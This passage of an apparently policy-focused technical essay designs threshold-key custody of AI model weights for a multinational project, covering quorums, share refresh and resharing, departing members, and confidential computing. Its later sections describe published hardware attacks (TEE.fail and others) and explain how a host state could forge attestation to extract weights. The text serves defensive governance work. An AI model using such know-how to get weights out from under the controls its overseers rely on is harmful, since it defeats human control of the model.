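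The four outsiders would each hold two shares instead of one. Tassa's own scheme avoids this by giving some holders values of the polynomial's derivative, which reveal less than values of the polynomial itself. Shares are only 32 bytes, so avoiding the extra ones isn't worth the more complicated software.

Each state can also set an internal rule for its own share. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, describes a treaty in which each country has a control team that cannot substitute for another country's. Each country decides how many of its team must agree, so one might require two people and another might use a hierarchy.

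Suppose each state divides its share among three offices and requires two of them to use it. If thieves have a 10% chance of robbing each office, they have a 2.8% chance of getting the state's share, and the chance that they get six states' shares falls to about 1 in 27 million. With the same 10% chance that each office is unavailable, the risk of lockout falls from 0.8% to 0.007%. Nested quorums can therefore reduce both risks, but the states must protect 27 pieces instead of nine.

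Offices of the same government are not independent. If a state splits its share among three offices, a president who can dismiss the heads of all three can probably obtain the share. An internal quorum therefore protects better against burglars and rogue officials than against the government itself.

A state may also want senior officials to stand in for absent ministers. It could give each minister three pieces and each senior official two, and require six. Two ministers, three officials, or one minister and two officials would then be enough. Simmons noted that separate schemes for each rank would exclude such mixed groups, a restriction few organisations would accept.

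Groups of states can also use nested quorums. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller countries could act as one collective approver. Later investors in a joint project could divide a single share among themselves, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of separate holders.

### Different thresholds for different actions

Mistakenly approving an evaluation does less harm than mistakenly approving an export, so an evaluation should need fewer states to agree. Simmons wanted to spare military officers from memorising several long codes, and showed that one set of shares can unlock different secrets depending on an extra piece of information that activates them. HSMs can store as many shares as necessary, so using a separate key for each action is simpler than using his scheme.

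Separate keys do not help if a low-threshold key can decrypt the same file as a high-threshold one. If any four states could obtain a checkpoint's data key for an evaluation, they could also use it to export the model. A low threshold is safe only if meeting it controls what a particular machine does and never gives the states a usable key.

For restarts, the temporary key in the cluster's HSM already works this way. A test site could have a similar HSM that would open a checkpoint only on machines running approved evaluation software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes AI chips that encrypt weights before sending them off the device, possibly so that only specified devices can decrypt them. This would make it harder to divert a checkpoint from the test site.

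A nine-member project might choose these thresholds:

| Action | States needed | How the project enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the weekly restart key | 5 | HSM in the training cluster |
| Ordering an evaluation | 4 | HSM at an approved test site |
| Approving a new deployment | 6 | Signed permit with an expiry date |
| Renewing an unchanged deployment | 5 | Signed permit |
| Exporting the weights | 6, including 2 from outside the Five Eyes | Threshold decryption |
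| Pausing training or deployment | 3 | Signed stop order |
| Deleting a model | 4 | Erasing shares |

Five states are enough to approve a restart because a restart returns the model to a cluster that was already running it. Starting a new training run is a larger decision and should probably require six. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests requiring several parties to sign before a frontier run can begin.

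Four states can block an export, so they should also be able to order the tests that would inform their decision. Thieves who stole four shares could order an unwanted evaluation but would not receive the weights.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes internal from external use. It proposes "model locking", in which researchers can train and test a model freely but need a key from an oversight body to use it outside authorised sites. It acknowledges that this does not prevent misuse inside those sites. A low threshold for evaluations also leaves such misuse possible, so the test software needs careful review.

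The lower threshold for renewals follows Aarne and Petrie's idea that extending existing rules should take fewer signatures than changing them. Four cautious states could then block a new hospital system but could not shut down an existing one by declining to renew it. The lower threshold should apply only if the model, software, site and purpose all stay the same.

Raising the export threshold to seven would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder to recover from a seizure. If a host state seized the main data centre and refused to cooperate, seven of the other eight founders would have to agree before they could open their copies elsewhere. The treaty could require unanimity for publishing the weights, since delaying publication does little harm. Cryptography could not enforce this requirement, however, because any state that obtains the plaintext weights through an approved export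 can publish them.

### Stopping and deleting with fewer states

The case for letting a minority of states stop the model is that a mistaken pause wastes computing time, while a mistaken decision to continue could do permanent damage. If each founding member's leader could use Forethought's kill switches alone, a 10% chance of theft per state would give thieves a 61% chance of obtaining the means to halt the project. Requiring three states to agree reduces this to 5.3%, and the chance that too few states are available to order a stop is only 0.0003%.

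A minority could still abuse a pause to extract concessions, so the pause order could lapse after two weeks unless five states extended it, and the same three states could be barred from repeating it without new evidence. The order could also halt training and new deployments but leave essential services running. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a veto over AI research would be easier to accept if chips for deployed systems could keep operating under basic rules.

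Deletion is irreversible, so it should take more states than a pause. Four is still a reasonable threshold under six-of-nine, because any four states can already make every sealed checkpoint unreadable by destroying their shares, leaving only five. A formal rule letting four order deletion gives them no new power over those files. It does let them order the erasure of plaintext copies in running machines, and it gives the other five notice and a chance to object. A threshold of two or three would make it easier for a rival government to destroy a model that had cost billions of dollars.

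Once four states have ordered a deletion, all nine should erase their shares, because no state can prove that it has kept no backup. If only those four had to erase theirs and one secretly kept a copy, six shares would survive, which is enough to use the key. With all nine required to erase, the key would be unusable even if five states kept copies.

Erasing the shares destroys access to everything encrypted under the project key. To delete one dangerous model and keep the rest, the project would need a separate key for each model, chosen before training began.

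## Replacing lost shares and removing a member state

A project that lasts for years will have to replace its key shares, because officials will misplace them, thieves may collect them one at a time, and governments will join and leave. Resharing issues new shares of the same project key and retires the old ones. The simplest kind, called a refresh, keeps the same holders and threshold. Resharing leaves the public key unchanged, so the training cluster can keep encrypting as before and the stored checkpoints don't have to change.

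### Refreshing the shares

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, described a refresh that works as follows:

1. Each state picks a random polynomial of the same degree as the original, but with a constant term of zero.
2. It privately sends every other state the value of this polynomial at that state's number.
3. Each state adds all the values it has received, and its own, to its old share.
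4. Each state erases its old share and the values.

The added polynomials are all zero at x = 0, so they leave the key alone while changing the shares at random.

In the 3-of-5 example, with the key 42 and arithmetic modulo 97, suppose the five states' polynomials add up to 30x + 11x².

| State | Old share | Adjustment | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
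| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

States 1, 3 and 5 use the same Lagrange coefficients as before: 14, 23 and 61. With the new shares, the sum is 6,735, which is again 42 modulo 97. If a thief has the old shares of states 1 and 3 and the new share of state 5, combining 64, 41 and 95 gives 68 instead of 42. The thief needs three shares from the same period.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. Refreshing the shares weekly gives thieves one week, instead of five years, to steal enough of them. Under the assumptions of the previous section, thieves had an 11% chance of holding six of nine shares after five years. Even yearly refreshes reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

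A dishonest state could sabotage a refresh by using a polynomial with a constant term of 1. The new shares would then reconstruct the key 43, which can't decrypt the weights. Feldman's check detects this if the recipients assume that every constant term is zero.

The full guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the holders misbehave in any one period. That covers five-of-nine but not six-of-nine, where five misbehaving states could not use the key but could stop the other four from using it. No refresh can change that, because four honest shares are too few to use the key. The procedure also settles some disputes by majority, so five dishonest states could outvote four honest ones about whose share is correct. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) presents a refresh for groups in which most holders may be dishonest. The details need expert review, since Nikov, Nikova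 and Preneel found attacks on published refresh schemes and had to modify them.

An interrupted refresh could destroy the key. Suppose five of nine states finish the refresh and erase their old shares before the network fails. The project then has five new shares and four old ones, and neither set reaches the required six. States should therefore keep their old shares until at least six have shown that their new ones work. Herzberg and colleagues assumed a common clock and messages that always arrive. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, drops the timing assumptions, so its refresh can withstand some attacks that delay messages or slow the holders' computers.

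### Resharing to a different group

A refresh cannot change the threshold or move the key to a new set of holders. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, solved this by having each old holder share its own share:

1. Each member of an old quorum treats its share as a secret and splits it among the new holders under the new rule.
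2. Each new holder multiplies the piece from each old holder by that old holder's Lagrange coefficient and adds up the results. The total is its new share.
3. Everyone erases the old shares and the pieces.

Suppose state 5 leaves the example group, and the others want a 3-of-4 rule. States 1, 2 and 3 form a quorum. Their refreshed shares are 8, 6 and 36, and their Lagrange coefficients are 3, −3 and 1. Each splits its share with a random polynomial, and state 4 receives the pieces 2, 94 and 30. It calculates 3 × 2 − 3 × 94 + 30 = −246, so its new share is 45 modulo 97. The four new shares are 66, 26, 19 and 45, and any three of them still give the key, 42. State 5 takes no part in the process, and nobody assembles the key during it.

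The new holders must use Feldman's method to check that the pieces from each old holder are consistent with one another. They must also compare the published constant term with the public counterpart of the old share, because Feldman's method doesn't show whether the holder split its real share or some other number. Without this comparison, one dishonest state could leave the new group with shares of a worthless key.

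### The cryptologists' election

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the field's leading conferences, lost part of the key needed to decrypt the ballots in its own election. Members voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November using Helios, which encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were required. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third had irretrievably lost his in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (quoted in Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

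The association voided the vote and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned. Yung co-wrote *Proactive Secret Sharing*, which includes a method for restoring lost shares. That method could not have helped, because it needs a quorum among the remaining holders, and a three-of-three rule requires all three.

The association had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the association evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The software also limited its choice. *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever with a guest who works on secure voting systems, explains that Helios itself had no m-of-n option, although other developers had probably added one to their own versions.

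For the new election, the IACR adopted a two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures for trustees. Readers of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) objected that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One suggested a three-of-five rule, which would still work after two lost keys and could only be abused by three trustees together, but would require two more trustees.

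Losing the key delayed the association by about a month. A joint AI project that lost its key might have to repeat a training run. If the new run cost $6.6 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, and each state independently had a 2% chance of permanently losing its share, the expected loss would be $1.1 billion under nine-of-nine but about $120,000 under six-of-nine. Retraining would also take months, and it would not recover the earlier checkpoints that investigators might need after an accident.

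A lockout would not immediately stop a model that was already running, because the machines running it would still have the plaintext weights. If the members discovered the problem before those machines were shut down, they could encrypt the weights under a new key. They should therefore test their shares before shutting down the last of the machines.

### Backups, tests and recovery

Each backup of a share gives thieves another copy to steal. Suppose every copy has a 10% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of becoming unavailable. If all nine states keep a second copy, the risk of lockout under six-of-nine falls from 0.8% to about 0.0001%, but the risk that thieves get a quorum rises from 0.006% to 0.23%. On these figures, the second copies are worthwhile only if theft would do less than about four times as much harm as lockout. A state can avoid much of the extra risk by encrypting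 its backup and storing the password at a different site, so that a thief has to rob both sites.

Backups also complicate refreshes. A copy in a distant vault is out of date after the next refresh and can no longer replace the working share, but a thief who collects six old copies from the same period can still calculate the key. Each state therefore has to update its backup at every refresh and destroy the previous one. If couriers have to travel to the vault, this is a good reason to refresh once or twice a year instead of weekly.

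States can check one another's shares without revealing them. The project encrypts a random number under its public key, and each state returns its partial decryption with the proof described earlier. A valid answer shows that the state still has a working share and HSM, and officials who can operate it, but not that it has the only copy of the share. The test number needs a label that nobody can alter, or someone could pass off a real data key as a test.

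A joint project might test its shares every three months, rather than once a year as is done for the internet's root key, and replace any lost shares immediately. A permanent lockout would then require four states to lose their shares in the same quarter.

Herzberg and colleagues' method for replacing a lost share needs a quorum of other holders. Each of them picks a random polynomial that is zero at the missing state's number. They exchange values of these polynomials and add them to their shares, much as in a refresh, then send the results to the state that lost its share. The added polynomials mask the curve by changing it everywhere except at that state's number.

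Suppose state 2 in the example loses its refreshed share of 6. States 1, 3 and 5 send it 91, 70 and 63 instead of their real shares of 8, 36 and 95. The curve through the sent values has height 34 at x = 0, so state 2 doesn't learn that the key is 42. The curve's height at x = 2 is 6, the missing share.

With nine members and a threshold of six, the others can replace up to three lost shares this way. The procedure also creates an opportunity for theft, because someone could impersonate a government and ask for its share. The others should send the masked shares only to a new HSM whose identity their own observers have checked. They should then run a refresh, since someone else may have the missing share.

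### What a departing state can keep

When a member leaves, the remaining eight states can reshare the project key among themselves. The departing state's share cannot be combined with the new shares, but it still works with the old ones. In the earlier example, state 5 left with the share 95. If states 1 and 3 secretly kept their old shares of 8 and 36, the three states could still calculate the key, 42. Resharing does not change the project key, so they could open checkpoints from before and after the departure.

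Under a six-of-nine quorum, the old shares remain usable until at least four holders have erased theirs, leaving no more than five. Desmedt and Jajodia show that, in general, n−m+1 holders must erase their shares. If the departing state keeps its share, four of the eight others must erase theirs. Otherwise, five remaining members could join with the departed state to decrypt a model against the wishes of the other three.

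A government cannot prove that it has erased every copy of an old share. Its HSM could sign a statement that the share had been deleted, and observers could watch technicians destroy the device, but neither would rule out a backup elsewhere. Governments would also have a motive to cheat, since an old share could help them if they were later excluded. Erasure is more believable if the HSMs have never allowed shares to be exported and foreign observers have watched every backup from the start.

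Refreshing shares regularly limits the damage when several members leave over the years. A state that left in 2028 and another that left in 2030 would have shares from different periods, which could not be combined. Each would need five partners that had kept shares from its own period.

### Resharing or a new project key

The remaining members could instead create a new project key without the departed state. The cluster would encrypt future checkpoints under the new public key, so the old shares could not open them. For existing checkpoints, a quorum of the old shareholders would release each data key to an approved machine, which would re-encrypt it under the new public key.

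This second step does not protect any copy the departed state already has. That state may hold an encrypted checkpoint at home, together with the data key encrypted under the old project key, and an old quorum could still open that checkpoint. Encrypting the entire checkpoint again with a new data key would not help either, because the old file would still exist.

| | Resharing the old key | Creating a new key |
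|---|---|---|
| Can six old shares open copies made before the departure? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they open checkpoints saved afterwards? | Yes | No |
| Who has to take part? | Six holders of the old key | The remaining members, plus six holders of the old key to convert old data keys |
| What changes in the cluster? | Nothing | The public key |

The project should probably create a new key to protect future work and reshare the old one so that the archive stays available to the eight remaining members. Converting the old data keys is worthwhile only for checkpoints that the departed state never received. Krawczyk's fragments would also help, because the departed state would not have a complete encrypted file.

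Permission to deploy is easier to take away, because the machines can stop accepting the departed state's signing key or an old joint one.

### The quorum after a departure

With eight members left, any three can block a decision if the threshold is six, and any five can decrypt the weights if it is five. The better threshold depends on who has left. If the Netherlands left Forethought's group of nine founders, a threshold of five would let the Five Eyes countries decrypt the weights on their own. With a threshold of six, they would still need one of the three other founders.

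If Canada left instead, the alliance would have four of the eight shares. A five-of-eight threshold would then preserve the original balance, because the alliance would need one outside partner and the four outsiders together could block it. A treaty could set the new threshold at two thirds of the members, rounded up, which gives six of eight in both cases. This rule is simple, but after Canada's exit the alliance would need two outside partners instead of one.

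A member state's departure is much more serious if that state has an absolute veto. If the United States held one of the two numbers that add up to the project key and left without cooperating, the other founders could not replace its number by resharing the other one. They could ask it to deposit its number with them in advance, but then the United States would no longer have an absolute veto.

### Suspension and expulsion

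A quorum can remove a member without that member's help. Under six-of-nine, any six of the other eight states can reshare the key and leave the ninth out. They can expel up to three members. If four states are expelled or leave together, the remaining five have one share too few and can neither open the archive nor reshare its key. They could still create a new key and encrypt any plaintext weights stored on machines they control.

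The treaty should require at least six states to vote for an expulsion, because five could not carry it out. Resharing the key works the same way whether or not the expulsion is lawful, so six governments could secretly reshare it among themselves, and the other three might find out only when their shares failed in a test.

Members can also use a refresh to suspend another member temporarily. Desmedt and Jajodia describe excluding holders from a refresh when an enemy has taken over their computers, and a project could do the same to a member accused of breaking the treaty. The others would refresh their shares without sending it the adjustments, so its share would go out of date. If an inquiry cleared the state, they could use the recovery procedure to give it a current share.

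This would let the project act quickly and decide on expulsion later. Old shares would still need to be erased, because the suspended state's old share would work with five others from the same period. Suspension also leaves fewer states to form a quorum, so while one member is suspended, any three of the others can block a decision.

### Admitting new members

The recovery procedure can also create a share for a new member. If a tenth state joins, six existing members can give it the height of the curve at x = 10. This is quick, but the threshold stays at six, so the rule becomes six-of-ten. An organisation that requires a majority has to raise its threshold as its membership grows, which a refresh cannot do. Desmedt and Jajodia use the United Nations as an example.

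Resharing can raise the threshold, for instance from six-of-nine to eight-of-twelve, but any six founders that kept their old shares could still use the old rule. The new members would have to trust at least four of the nine founders to erase their old shares. Creating a new key under the eight-of-twelve rule would remove the need for this trust for later checkpoints.

A new key would also let the founders decide how much of the archive to share. A newcomer with a share of the old project key gains a say over every model encrypted under it, including models it did not help to pay for, whereas a share of only the new key would limit its say to models from after it joined. The founders might start with that limit and extend the newcomer's say to older models after a few years.

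### When the departing state is a host

A departing member with only a share can refuse to help, keep its encrypted files and try to recruit five partners. A host state has the buildings, the staff and the HSM with the temporary restart key, and it could seize any running machines that hold plaintext weights. The other members can let the key expire within a week and refuse to renew deployment permits, but neither step would remove weights the host had already copied.

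Britain's loss of access to part of Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, is a useful precedent. Galileo has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for government-authorised users only (UK Space Agency, 2018). Britain helped pay for the system and hosted some of its equipment. The research company GlobalData estimated that Britain funded about 12% of Galileo's annual budget and received 15% of the work, according to Verdict.

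Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave the EU, and the EU began moving sensitive functions out of Britain while it was still a member. On 24 January 2018, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/115* transferred Britain's part of the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre to Spain. It cited the protection of classified information and restrictions on exporting cryptographic equipment and the technology of Galileo's encrypted service. The new site was to open with limited facilities in March 2018 and be fully operational by the end of March 2019.

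This move was fairly easy because the British site, at Swanwick in southern England, was a back-up for the main centre in France. GPS World's *Brexit fallout Galileo center moves from UK to Spain* reports that the centre controls access to the satellite system, but that Swanwick had only one full-time employee at the time. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would be much harder to replace.

The EU also had ground stations on Ascension and the Falkland Islands, which are British territories. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/488*, dated 25 March 2019, removed both from the list of sites. Stations could operate outside the EU if the host agreed to suitable security arrangements, but without such an agreement the equipment had to be removed. According to the decision, removing and relocating it would take time, even if Britain left later than planned.

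Britain meanwhile prepared to keep using the encrypted service. *The Public Regulated Service (Galileo) Regulations 2018* (2018) came into force on 1 October that year. On 2 October 2020, the European Commission excluded Britain from the service under Article 127(7)(b) of the Withdrawal Agreement, which allowed exceptions to the rule that EU law would continue to apply during the transition period. The UK Space Agency's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Regulated Service (Galileo) (Revocation) Regulations 2022* (2022) records that Britain's licences were terminated and that it was no longer able to use the service. Britain revoked its regulations on 4 July 2022.

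A joint AI project could copy two features of this arrangement. The treaty could let the other members start moving sensitive equipment as soon as a host gives notice that it will leave. It could also let them cut off a departing state's access to sensitive functions early, even if other parts of the agreement continue for a transitional period.

According to the British government's guidance, *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, Britain can no longer take part in developing Galileo, but British phones and businesses can still use the open signal. Britain also joined Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, from 1 January 2024 under an agreement reached the previous September. A former member of an AI project might similarly keep using a hosted model as a customer, without a share of the key, and later rejoin parts of the project.

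The precedent is less reassuring about the weights themselves. The operator of a navigation service can shut out a former member by withholding current keys, because the service depends on a continuing signal. But a state that leaves an AI project may already have everything it needs to run the model. Britain also negotiated its exit over years and did not seize the equipment on its territory. The project should therefore place its main data centres in states whose departure it could survive, and keep encrypted copies of the weights and enough chips elsewhere to continue.

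### Ending the project

If the project ends, the members could destroy the weights or give every member a copy. To destroy them, all nine states would erase their shares and wipe the plaintext weights from every running machine. Wiping the machines is harder to verify than erasing the shares.

Giving each of the nine members a copy of the weights would reward every state that had paid for the model, and no member would have to fear that a former host had the only working version. But any member could then sell, alter or publish the weights, and thieves could target the one with the weakest security. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, distributing nine copies would be only slightly safer than publishing it.

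Under a six-of-nine quorum, six states that want copies of the weights can decrypt them even if the other three object, but four states that want the weights destroyed can prevent this by erasing their shares. If five states want copies, three want destruction and one is undecided, the checkpoints stay sealed but recoverable until the ninth state decides.

Machines already running the model would keep running it until that decision was made, so their hosts would have the advantage in a long dispute. The treaty should therefore set a default before training begins. For example, all permits could expire six months after dissolution, and observers could watch the hosts wipe their machines. The members could keep the sealed archive for another five years in case of lawsuits or accident investigations, then erase their shares unless six states had agreed otherwise. The HSMs and regular tests would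 need funding until then, so the founders should set aside the money at the start.

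## Plaintext weights in accelerator memory

A quorum can keep a stored checkpoint encrypted for decades. But once the model is running, the chips' memory holds readable copies of the weights, and the safety of those copies depends on the machines, the building and the government that controls the territory.

### Why a running model needs readable weights

Running a model is mostly multiplying by its weights. Encrypted weights look like random bits, so multiplying by them would produce nonsense. Some cryptographic methods can compute on weights that are encrypted or split into shares, but ordinary AI software can't. Training also needs the unencrypted weights because it adjusts them at every step.

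A chip could in principle keep its weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them just before each multiplication. The main obstacle is speed. A GPU from NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which entered production in 2026, can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, about 2,700 times the speed at which the CryptoTensors software encrypted its test file. Dedicated circuits could work much faster, and server processors already have them for their own, slower memory. Even then, the weights would be readable inside the chip during multiplication.

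While a model runs, its weights are mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. They usually pass through host memory first, the memory modules attached to the server's central processor (CPU). They also travel over the links between the CPU and the GPUs, and sometimes over the links between GPUs.

### One decryption, many copies

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the weights of a 2-terabyte model barely fit on seven of them. Eight would leave about 300 gigabytes for processing users' requests. At eight GPUs per copy, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 such GPUs, could hold nine complete copies. According to NVIDIA, the rack's CPUs have another 54 terabytes of memory, enough for 27 more.

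Operators run many copies of the model, called replicas, because each can serve only a limited number of users at once. The 512 chips in the earlier permit example could hold 64 replicas, or 256 if the operator compressed the model to four bits per weight, and a thief could steal the weights from any one of them.

After a single decryption, the quorum keeps its veto only as long as no one copies the weights off these machines. The 0.006% risk calculated earlier for six-of-nine covers only theft of the shares. If there is a 10% chance that someone copies the weights out of the host's data centre, the project's risk is at least 10% under any threshold. Running the model in three countries, each with the same independent risk, would raise that minimum to 27%.

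### What confidential computing encrypts

AI servers that use confidential computing run the approved program in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated partition of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts with a temporary key. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the protected area to its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The details come mainly from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the H100.

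| Where the weights are | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | The CPU encrypts it | Equipment attached to the memory modules |
| CPU–GPU link | AES-GCM encryption | Some message headers and timing |
| GPU–GPU links, Hopper | No encryption in the eight-GPU mode | All the traffic |
| GPU–GPU links, Blackwell | Encryption for up to eight GPUs | Links beyond the eight |
| HBM on the H100 | Firewalls block the host's access, but the data is unencrypted | Probes inside the chip package |

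The gap in Hopper matters because a large model needs several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the heading *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. The attack may be harder for a criminal than for a government because, according to the same reply, the equipment to decode NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to get.

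Other features limit what the operator can learn or keep. The GPU disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. It also destroys its temporary encryption keys when it resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

The protection reduces inference throughput only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on a Blackwell Ultra server. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input. The average loss over the 14 tests was 3.9%, so the headline figure of 98% of normal performance is close to the best case. A site with 64 replicas of the model could make up the average loss by adding three more. The tests covered only inference (running a finished model), so they don't show how much the protection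 would slow training.

In the same post, NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check when the program starts. A joint project should repeat it whenever a permit comes up for renewal. Otherwise, the states' only technical evidence about a machine that had been running for three months would be what it reported on the first day.

### Protection for a whole rack

The NVL72 removes the limit of eight GPUs. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the system encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and was the first product to extend confidential computing to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation at that scale. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

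The larger protected area would make it simpler for a joint project to serve big models. A rack's 20.7 terabytes of HBM could hold the 14 terabytes needed to train a trillion-parameter model, but training on one rack would be far too slow. Training would spread over hundreds of racks, and the traffic between them would need separate encryption. NVIDIA sells networking software for this that it says encrypts up to 800 gigabits per second.

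Encrypting every link still leaves plaintext at the ends. It also makes the members more dependent on NVIDIA, which supplies the CPUs, the GPUs and the connections between them.

That dependence is hard to reduce by inspection. NVIDIA leaves much of the design of the H100's protection undocumented, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works from patents, open parts of the software and experiments. They found that some control messages have readable headers, which someone controlling the host could watch and partly manipulate. They also point out that the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers published flaws in AMD's virtual machines from 2022 to 2025 and in Intel's from 2023 to 2026, many of which required prompt updates.

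### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, three attacks by university researchers broke the CPU side of confidential computing with cheap equipment. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected data |
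| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Stolen keys and forged attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. They say it leaves no trace and has no easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware design. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and readily available second-hand electronics were enough to build it, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker with the stolen key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected.

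TEE.fail, from the same two universities, matters most for AI because it works on current server processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the physical part of the attack takes about three minutes. Earlier work had estimated that equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call a vast overestimate. They stole an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They then ran unprotected GPU programs while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks with evidence from a GPU in a different computer.

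None of the three attacks read weights directly from a GPU's HBM. They were not tested on NVIDIA's Vera CPUs, so they don't show whether the newest racks are vulnerable. But they break the protection around the confidential virtual machine, which handles the data key when it loads a model.

### What the makers leave out

NVIDIA's stated protections do not quite match those of the processor makers it relies on. In NVIDIA's August 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and specifically mention interposers on memory connections. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. However, NVIDIA's system relies on Intel or AMD to protect the host memory, and both companies exclude interposers. After the researchers disclosed their attack, Intel confirmed in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the attack extended to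 its newer Xeon processors, but it kept such attacks out of scope. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's paper might reasonably have expected protection that no supplier offered.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update. The researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, but states that divide a key because they do not trust one another can hardly do so.

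### How forged attestation defeats a quorum

A host with a stolen attestation key could use an unprotected computer to produce the evidence that the states check before they help release a data key. The evidence would include a genuine certificate, a matching software hash and the states' random numbers. Only the claim that the approved program was running in protected memory would be false. Each state would encrypt its partial decryption with a temporary key that the host controlled, and the host could combine six of these partial decryptions to get the data key.

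Even requiring all nine states to approve would not help, because they would all examine the same forged evidence, much as the Bybit signers all looked at the same false web page. The states would have approved the right model, software and purpose, and would believe the deployment had gone as planned.

If the states accepted any processor of a certain type, the host might be able to use a key from one bought elsewhere, without touching a machine in the project's data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe two responses already under way among blockchain projects, which are to verify that a machine is in a secure location and to accept only individually listed processors. A joint project should do the second, with officials from several states recording the identity of every CPU and GPU at installation. A host would then have to attack one of the listed machines, in a room that its partners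 could watch.

Location checks alone would do little against the host, because its own data centre is the approved location.

### When the attacker owns the building

Confidential computing is designed mainly for companies that rent servers. These companies worry about hackers, other customers and a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider, but they can rely on the provider's physical security. In a joint AI project, the host state controls the physical security, and these products are least equipped to protect against such an adversary.

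A host would have both kinds of access that TEE.fail requires. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker might reach a server, and a host could use either. Gu and colleagues explain that opening a chip package to probe its HBM is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This strongly deters a thief with one chance, but a host with thousands of chips would have time to learn how to do it and could ruin hundreds of them in the process.

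A laboratory might also try to extract a GPU's identity key, which the maker fixes permanently in the chip. Unlike the weights in memory, this key remains when the power goes off. None of the 2025 attacks extracted an identity key from a GPU.

The United States would be an especially hard host to guard against, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If a maker certified a chip that lacked the usual protection, the host could defeat attestation without opening a server. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has done so, but the Crypto AG affair is reason enough for partners not to rely on a maker's certificate alone.

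### Security levels for AI developers

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, the first is meant to stop amateurs and untargeted attacks, and the fifth to stop the most capable states, whose operations may involve more than a thousand people. These states might hack the developer, recruit its staff, tamper with its equipment before delivery, study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions or, as a last resort, storm the building.

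The defences at the top level resemble those of a secret military site, with isolated computers, thick walls, armed guards and vetted staff. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights.

RAND's levels are a useful standard for keeping outsiders away from a joint project's data centre. But they cover attackers who have to get past the defences, whereas a host government could be running them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop state thieves without government help. In a joint project, the host government is best placed to provide that help, but its access also puts it in the best position to steal the weights.

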